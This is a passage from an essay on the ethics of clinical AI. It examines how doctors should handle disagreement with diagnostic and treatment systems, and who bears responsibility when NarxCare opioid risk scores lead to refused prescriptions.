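Pozzi and her co-authors would redesign the niche to allow the parallel judgement already described for pain care. A doctor who already has a view of the case can compare it with the output, which addresses the third step of the argument. Pozzi and van den Hoven think that designers have a duty to build workplaces that protect doctors' autonomy and responsibility, and that doctors share this duty, individually and as a profession.

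Many current tools make this difficult. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, observe that diagnostic AI increasingly delivers a conclusion before the clinician has formed one. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* calls the term "decision support" a misnomer for tools that hand users a ready-made conclusion. In intensive care, the alarm may be why the doctor comes to the bed. Doctors could get around this by recording their own estimate of each patient's risk during ward rounds, before any alarm sounds. This would give them an independent estimate, though it might be some hours out of date by the time they needed it.

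It is less obvious what the doctor should do if her independent view differs from the output. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, quoted in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, say that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should align her verdict with it. If they are right, forming her own view first may seem like a waste of time.

An invented example, which does not come from any of these authors, shows why it is not. Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a clinician 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

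| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 720 | 180 |
| **System wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The clinician and the system disagree in 260 cases, or 26%, and the system is right in 180 of those, or about 69%. If the clinician can learn nothing more, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should defer. To that extent the example supports the obligation to comply in an emergency. But one kind of mistake is often worse than the other. When they disagree, the system is right 2.25 times as often as she is, so she should overrule it if wrongly following it would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it.

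A clinician who forms her own judgement but defers to the system whenever they disagree is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the same as one who simply copies the system. But she also knows which 260 cases are doubtful. When she and the system agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or 97%. The clinician who copies is wrong in 100 cases and cannot tell which, although an independent judgement would have differed from the system's in 80 of them. If a further test could settle the doubtful cases with 95% accuracy, the first clinician would be right in about 967 cases.

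In practice, the clinician's and the system's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and a system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may repeat their mistakes. The clinician and the system would then be wrong together more often, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. Showing the clinician the system's output first would weaken that evidence further.

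Even clinicians who form their own view may abandon it when an AI disagrees, which is a problem for the remedy. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a computational pathology study in which highly trained experts, working under acute time pressure, sometimes dropped their own correct assessments in favour of wrong AI suggestions.

This does not show that the pathologists were foolish to give way. In the invented example, a clinician who sensibly deferred every time would lose 80 correct answers but fix 180 wrong ones. To judge the pathologists, one would also have to count how often the AI corrected their mistakes. According to the same article, people in recent trials agreed with a system's errors more often the more useful they thought it was, and non-specialists were the most likely to accept a wrong classification. This is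 worrying because non-specialists have the most to gain from such tools.

### When doctor and system disagree about treatment

Many treatment decisions, unlike yes-or-no questions, have no single right answer. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) think the debate has focused too much on diagnosis. In their own case, a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

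An untreated acute embolism can be fatal in up to 30% of cases. The standard treatment is anticoagulants (blood thinners), which can cause serious bleeding. This patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease. Small clots of this kind may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would instead give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

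Pozzi and colleagues reject three general ways of settling such a disagreement, although they accept that each may sometimes be appropriate. The first is to defer to the system. Bjerring and Busch defend this, arguing that the system has more knowledge. Grote and Berens defend it more mildly, with the example of a dermatologist and an algorithm that are equally confident about different diagnoses. They think deferring would be reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts.

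Pozzi and her co-authors reply that good performance does not make a system an expert whose judgment should be final. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, but Dr Parker can see how the patient is doing and hear about earlier bad experiences with anticoagulants. She also has tacit knowledge from years of practice. Bjerring and Busch allow that such knowledge may sometimes excuse a doctor who departs from the system, but she would still have to justify herself.

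Pozzi and colleagues may underestimate PE-TER in this example. They say that it can adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, but later suppose that it relies mainly on the scan. They also have it compare this patient with people who are "overall healthy", despite the patient's kidney disease. If the system ignored the patient's history, Dr Parker has an obvious reason to discount its advice. But if it took the history into account, she has less of an advantage over it, and the argument for deferring to it is stronger than they suggest.

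The second approach is to let the human overrule the system, as both the EU's AI Act and World Health Organization guidance require. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules do not specify when overruling is appropriate, so a doctor might discard good advice just because they dislike algorithms. They mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerized safety system. They acknowledge that similar cases in medicine have not been studied enough.

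They also say that this approach leaves no room for compromise. Dr Parker might, for example, respond to PE-TER's advice by prescribing a short course of anticoagulants. This objection is weaker than their complaint about vagueness. The rules they quote let doctors override a system without requiring them to reject everything it recommends, so she could prescribe the short course under the existing rules.

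The third approach comes from Kempt and Nagel, who proposed in 2022 that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should ask a second doctor. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a machine cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues answer that an embolism needs prompt treatment and that the second doctor might recommend yet another option. Their point about time is odd, because Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, which presumably leaves time to ask a second doctor.

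A second opinion can also improve accuracy. In the invented example, suppose a second clinician was also right 80% of the time and made errors independently of the others. This clinician would settle 208 of the 260 disagreements correctly, raising the number of correct decisions from 900 to 928. Doctors with similar training would probably share some errors, which would make the improvement smaller.

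Their stronger objection is that the rule applies only when doctor and system disagree. When both are wrong in the same way, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation", the agreement makes the doctor more confident in a mistake. This happens in 20 of the 1,000 cases in the table, and doctors who seek a second opinion only after a disagreement would catch none of them.

### Finding out what the disagreement is about

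Pozzi and colleagues think that all three approaches share a mistaken picture of authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence on the question. They want doctors to treat an AI output as one more piece of evidence instead. This is compatible with the argument about harmful dependence. The doctor in that argument complies because she has no other evidence she can use in time, whereas Dr Parker has some.

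What she should do then depends on the source of the disagreement. Her judgment and PE-TER's output may be based on different evidence, for example if the system has only the scan and she has examined the patient. They may be based on the same evidence weighed differently, since there is no objective standard for how much risk of bleeding is acceptable. Or the disagreement may be about values. Full treatment and close monitoring are both cautious choices, but the first guards against the clot and the second against bleeding. In that case, she can't settle the disagreement with a figure like 69%, because accuracy doesn't determine which danger matters more to this patient.

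The doctor can respond differently to each kind of disagreement. If evidence is missing, she can repeat a test or look for more information. If the disagreement is about risk, she can adjust the dose, change the treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. If it is about values, the natural step is to ask the patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that when the doctor and the system agree on the diagnosis but not on the treatment, the doctor has a duty to be open with the patient about the diagnosis.

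They therefore think disagreement can be valuable, because it can reveal reasonable uncertainty that would otherwise go unnoticed and make doctors more careful. The table supports this for simple diagnoses, where disagreement identifies the doubtful cases. It gives less support to their example of the short course of anticoagulants, which they present as a better-informed decision. Taking both views into account does not by itself make this compromise better. If the clot needs no treatment, even a short course exposes the patient to a needless risk of bleeding, and if it needs the full dose, a short course may not be enough.

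There is also a practical difficulty, which Pozzi and colleagues partly recognize. Dr Parker can't tell what kind of disagreement she is facing unless she knows what PE-TER took into account. Pozzi and colleagues note that the more types of evidence a system can process, the harder it is for her to see which of them mattered. The most capable systems may therefore produce the disagreements that are hardest to classify.

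In their recent editorial *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma also recommend treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. They suggest that systems should show how uncertain their outputs are, warn doctors when a patient's data are incomplete, and indicate when a recommendation leaves out information that only the patient can supply. If PE-TER displayed a notice that its recommendation left out the patient's experience with anticoagulants, Dr Parker would see at once where her own knowledge was most useful.

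Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine should not have one standard protocol for every disagreement. That seems right for a case like Dr Parker's, but they criticised the rules on overruling for giving doctors too little guidance, and the same criticism could apply to their own conclusion. In intensive care, where a doctor may have only minutes, a hospital could at least decide beforehand which alarms staff should act on immediately and which they may first check against their own assessment.

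## Who answers for a decision made with AI

NarxCare officially leaves every decision to the clinician, but an invented case shows why this doesn't settle who is responsible. A woman with long-standing back pain moves to a new town and sees a doctor at the local hospital. NarxCare gives her a high score for overdose risk. She explains that three specialists prescribed for her last year and that she took every dose as directed. The doctor examines her, believes her, and thinks she should stay on her current opioid.

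This doctor listens to his patient and, unlike many doctors in intensive care, has time to form his own view. He may still refuse her because he is afraid of what could happen to him.

### The risk of prescribing

According to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, American doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and may even lose their licences, so in effect they have to accept the score. Their source, Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), describes a less direct threat. By Oliva's count, 27 states required prescribers to consult the prescription database in 2019. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, searches the same data for doctors who seem to prescribe too much. Those doctors risk a criminal investigation, the loss of their registration to prescribe controlled drugs, or prison.

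A duty to check the database does not oblige a doctor to follow the score. The doctor worries that an investigator will later find this patient among his prescriptions and ask why he ignored the warning. Oliva cites a 2020 study that found that pain specialists were the DEA's favourite target in opioid-prescribing prosecutions, and a legal article that says an investigation alone can be "devastating". Buonora and colleagues, clinicians who wrote about NarxCare in 2024, worry about what happens "if our best judgment conflicts with fear of criminal liability". Doctors are clearly afraid, and with some reason, but none of this evidence shows how likely one careful, well-documented prescription is to cause trouble, which is what the doctor in the example most needs to know.

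Bamboo Health's own statements support him. Its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* repeats the company's warning against deciding on a score alone and adds that the overdose score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also changed its opioid labelling requirements in 2025. Lubell (2025), in *New FDA opioid labeling keep focus on individualized care*, reports for the American Medical Association that the change supports decisions based on each patient's risks and benefits.

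Refusing her may also carry a legal risk. Pendo and Oliva (2024) argue that patients could challenge score-based refusals as disability discrimination under three federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act, which has had a rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms since 2024. They are proposing a way to bring such cases, and a doctor probably still fears the DEA more. But following the score may protect him from only one of the two risks. The claim that compliance is the safe course is therefore too strong as a statement of the law, though it may accurately describe how a doctor sees the situation.

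### Whether the doctor is in control

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio would say that a doctor who refuses out of fear lacks meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed this concept in 2018 by extending John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions to groups of people who use a technology together. Meaningful human control requires more than a "human in the loop" who makes the final choice. The whole system of software, people and rules must meet two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the system must both understand what the technology can do and be aware of being morally responsible for its behaviour.

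One can test for tracking in the example by changing the facts. If the woman had admitted to selling her tablets, the doctor should refuse her. If fear makes him refuse her even when she is honest, neither her reasons nor his judgement affects the outcome. Tracking can also fail earlier, even with a fearless doctor. Some patients never get to give their reasons, because doctors treat them as data or because they have lost confidence or learned to keep quiet.

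The result is a responsibility gap, in which a decision involving AI wrongs someone and no human meets the conditions for being responsible. The best-known kind concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci have described others, in which professionals cannot justify a decision to the person it affects or cannot live up to their own standards. The doctor who refuses has both problems. He can tell the woman her score, but he cannot give her a medical reason for refusing, since he thinks she should have the drug. Legal liability normally encourages professionals to take responsibility. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that here it discourages them, because a doctor feels safest when he follows the score.

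One could still trace the refusal to the legislators who wrote the rules and the company that built the score, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio reply that this isn't enough, because these people cannot account for the responsibilities that arise between a particular doctor, patient and system. A legislator or software developer has not examined this woman and cannot lower her dose next week if it makes her drowsy. They seem right that such people lack control over her treatment, but legislators may still deserve blame if their rules made it impossible for the doctor to have that control.

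Pozzi and Santoni de Sio concentrate on tracking and leave tracing aside, which is a pity because tracing seems to fail here too. The doctor knows he is morally responsible but can't see how the score works, while the company that understands the score denies making prescribing decisions. Nobody clearly has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

Some philosophers think a lack of understanding matters less than this. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, argues that people can use opaque systems accountably without explanations of their outputs. On that view, the doctor could answer for relying on a score by pointing to good evidence that it works. The evidence for NarxCare is thin. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* describes three public studies of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, which found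 the overdose score somewhat predictive and about as good as simple "red flag" rules. At the time, nobody had tested whether using the score led to fewer overdoses or deaths.

Some of a doctor's duties come from his profession. Pozzi and van den Hoven say that physicians should take a patient's account seriously and involve her in deciding what to do next. They want doctors to have a professional duty to guard against trusting computers too much, so that a score does not replace what the patient says. As part of the duty they share with designers, doctors must also monitor whether their working conditions still allow them to do their job responsibly. For example, the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022) wrote to the state to ask how it used NarxCare's overdose and addiction scores. The society strongly supported prescription monitoring in general. A medical society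 can ask such questions with less risk than a single doctor whose prescriptions the DEA may be examining.

### The company behind the score

Philip Nickel's discretionary account of trust, which Durán and Pozzi discuss in their survey, starts with a physician who gives an AI system limited authority to answer a question, such as which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The physician expects the system to work as it should, and the corresponding obligation falls on its designers and developers, whom the physician trusts "through the AI application". In Nickel's terms, the system is the object of the obligation but does not bear it. Durán and Pozzi object that it is unclear where the trust lies, since it seems to amount to trust in the developers.

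Nickel's physician decides to hand over some authority, but Oliva doubts that clinicians in the opioid case rely on the scores entirely voluntarily. A doctor who follows a score because he fears the DEA has not trusted its makers, yet they surely still owe him a system that works.

Margit Sutrop's reductive account removes the ambiguity in Nickel's. She holds that people who speak of trusting AI mean trusting those who develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi find this appealing but point out that many systems learn and adapt, so engineers cannot always foresee a harmful output. This is true of some systems, but it hardly excuses the makers of NarxCare. Bamboo Health describes the overdose score as a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with ten inputs from the prescription database. Even if its makers do not foresee every wrong score, they can foresee that a busy doctor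 will read a high one as a warning about the patient.

Joanna Bryson thinks talk of trusting AI is dangerous. She warns that companies will escape liability by blaming a system's supposed autonomy or consciousness when something goes wrong. Durán and Pozzi count this among the substantial objections to trust in AI, and agree that letting designers evade their duties is especially unsatisfactory where blame matters most. But they don't conclude that people should give up the idea of trusting AI.

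Nickel, Sutrop and Bryson disagree about whether anyone can trust AI, but none of them holds the system itself responsible. Neither do NarxCare's makers, who place responsibility on the doctor. This can leave the patient in much the same position as if they had blamed the software. In a promotional sheet, Bamboo Health (2022) quotes a study that found NarxCare an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". Promoting the score as a risk screener is hard to reconcile with insisting that it predicts nothing about an overdose. Both claims may be defensible, since screening for misuse differs from predicting a death, but a doctor looking at a three-digit score could easily miss the difference.

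If the company published its full model, outsiders could check which data NarxCare uses. The company says it already gives its clients the inputs and their weights, but its clients are mainly state programmes and pharmacy chains, not patients. It also denies that NarxCare has ever contained criminal records or histories of sexual assault, both of which Oliva lists as inputs. She took the criminal cases from one of the company's own product sheets, for Virginia.

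### The hospital

The woman may blame the hospital more than the doctor or the company. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) ask when patients can properly distrust an institution. They begin with Katherine Hawley's account, in which trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment to do something and relying on her to do it. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to keep it. If a colleague often shares her leftover lunch and one day brings none, nobody should distrust her, because she never committed to feeding anyone.

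Hawley thought this distinction between trust and reliance was unnecessary for groups. De Proost and Pozzi disagree, because a hospital commits itself to caring for people who depend on it, and they can rightly feel betrayed if it breaks that commitment. Drawing on Demir-Doğuoğlu and McLeod's feminist critique of Hawley, they add that a patient can distrust a hospital and still rely on it because she has nowhere else to go, and that she can distrust it because it seems to lack a commitment it ought to have.

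The first condition clearly fits the woman in the example, who needs a prescription from somebody. The second is harder to apply, since one refusal by a frightened doctor is weak evidence of what the hospital is committed to. If the hospital told its doctors never to prescribe against a score, she would have much better grounds.

She may not be able to find out whether such a rule exists. Large organisations tend to become difficult to understand and assess, which Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd call institutional opacity. De Proost and Pozzi argue that machine learning makes this worse, especially for conditions such as pain. A patient with a broken leg can usually get treatment without understanding how the hospital works, but a patient with a high score needs to know what she could say that would make a difference and who has the power to act on it.

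They also say patients have no effective way to clear their records. Bamboo Health says a patient or her doctor can ask the state's administrator to correct wrong data. This might not have helped Kathryn, whose pets' medicines counted towards her score. The database may have correctly recorded what a pharmacy dispensed in her name, and the mistake was to assume she took it.

De Proost and Pozzi argue that distrust can be a sensible way for people whom medicine has treated badly, including many Black Americans, to protect themselves. They therefore do not want hospitals simply to persuade patients to be more trusting. Hospitals should first acknowledge the wrong they have done, although this alone does not entitle them to renewed trust. They should then adapt their rules to individual patients and use what different people can contribute.

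These proposals are rather general, but in the example they might mean that the hospital tells the woman a score affected her treatment and helps her check her record. The hospital might also promise to support any doctor who prescribes against a score and writes down good reasons. That promise would probably help her doctor the most, although a hospital cannot protect him from a federal agency.

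### Lawmakers and regulators

Only legislators and regulators can change the rules that frighten him. Oliva wants the FDA to regulate risk scores as medical devices, so that their makers would have to show they are safe and effective. The Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit group, petitioned the FDA to classify NarxCare this way, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). The FDA rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds, as Anson notes in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, although Inside Health Policy reported that the agency would investigate. Another group, representing clinicians and pain patients, later asked for a formal review, according to *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025).

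At the start of 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, call the changes more measured than some people expected. But the agency presented them as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation", so there is little reason to expect it to do what Oliva wants soon.

Testing the score would not remove the fear of prosecution, though. Both of Pozzi's papers on the physician's role draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of life have their own standards. Medical care, for example, should go to those who need it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio complain that cost-efficiency standards have invaded medicine. Policing seems an even better example of an outside standard entering medicine, since Oliva shows that law enforcement agencies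 funded and shaped the monitoring programmes from the start.

The two spheres also measure success differently. Oliva reports that opioid prescriptions fell by 60% between 2012 and 2019, yet more than 90,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2020, a record at the time. Most of these deaths involved illicit drugs, and the figures do not show that monitoring caused them. But a legislator who looked only at prescriptions would count a patient who had turned to street drugs as a success. Legislators should at least include patients' health when they measure success, and give doctors some protection when they prescribe carefully and in good faith.

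Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want much broader reform, including long-term research programmes, new ways of developing technology in which universities, companies and local communities work together, and limits on the power of large technology companies. They also want patients and clinicians to have real power over how developers design and introduce medical AI. They argue that consultation alone is not enough, because designers may use what patients and clinicians say for the designers' own purposes.

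### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone responsible

If the doctor, the company, the hospital and the legislature are all responsible, each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". De Proost and Pozzi reply that people can hold an institution itself to account and direct their resentment at it instead of at the individuals who work there. This works well when a single hospital has made a bad decision, but less well in the opioid case, where the hospital, the company, the state and the DEA are separate institutions and can blame each other just as individuals can.

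Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's claim that nobody can stand in for the physician suggests a better answer, because it implies that the parties have different duties. The doctor owes the woman an honest judgement about her pain, even if the company has tested its score badly. The company has to provide evidence that the score works, even if every doctor ignores it. Separating these duties helps decide what each of them should do next. It is less useful once a patient has been harmed and a court has to divide the blame. A fuller account of tracing might have helped there.

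A doctor treating a patient now might also complain that structural reform will come too late. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio largely concede this. They call their approach an initial step, leave concrete proposals to future research, and say that fixing even this one system's problems requires wider social and political change.

In the meantime, the doctor can look up the prescriptions behind the score, ask the woman about them, and record why he disagrees with it. If he is still afraid to prescribe, he should at least weigh the danger of refusing. Oliva warns that patients may turn to illicit drugs or kill themselves when doctors abruptly take them off opioids. Pozzi doesn't say in either of her papers on the physician's role how much risk to his own career the doctor must accept for the woman's sake.
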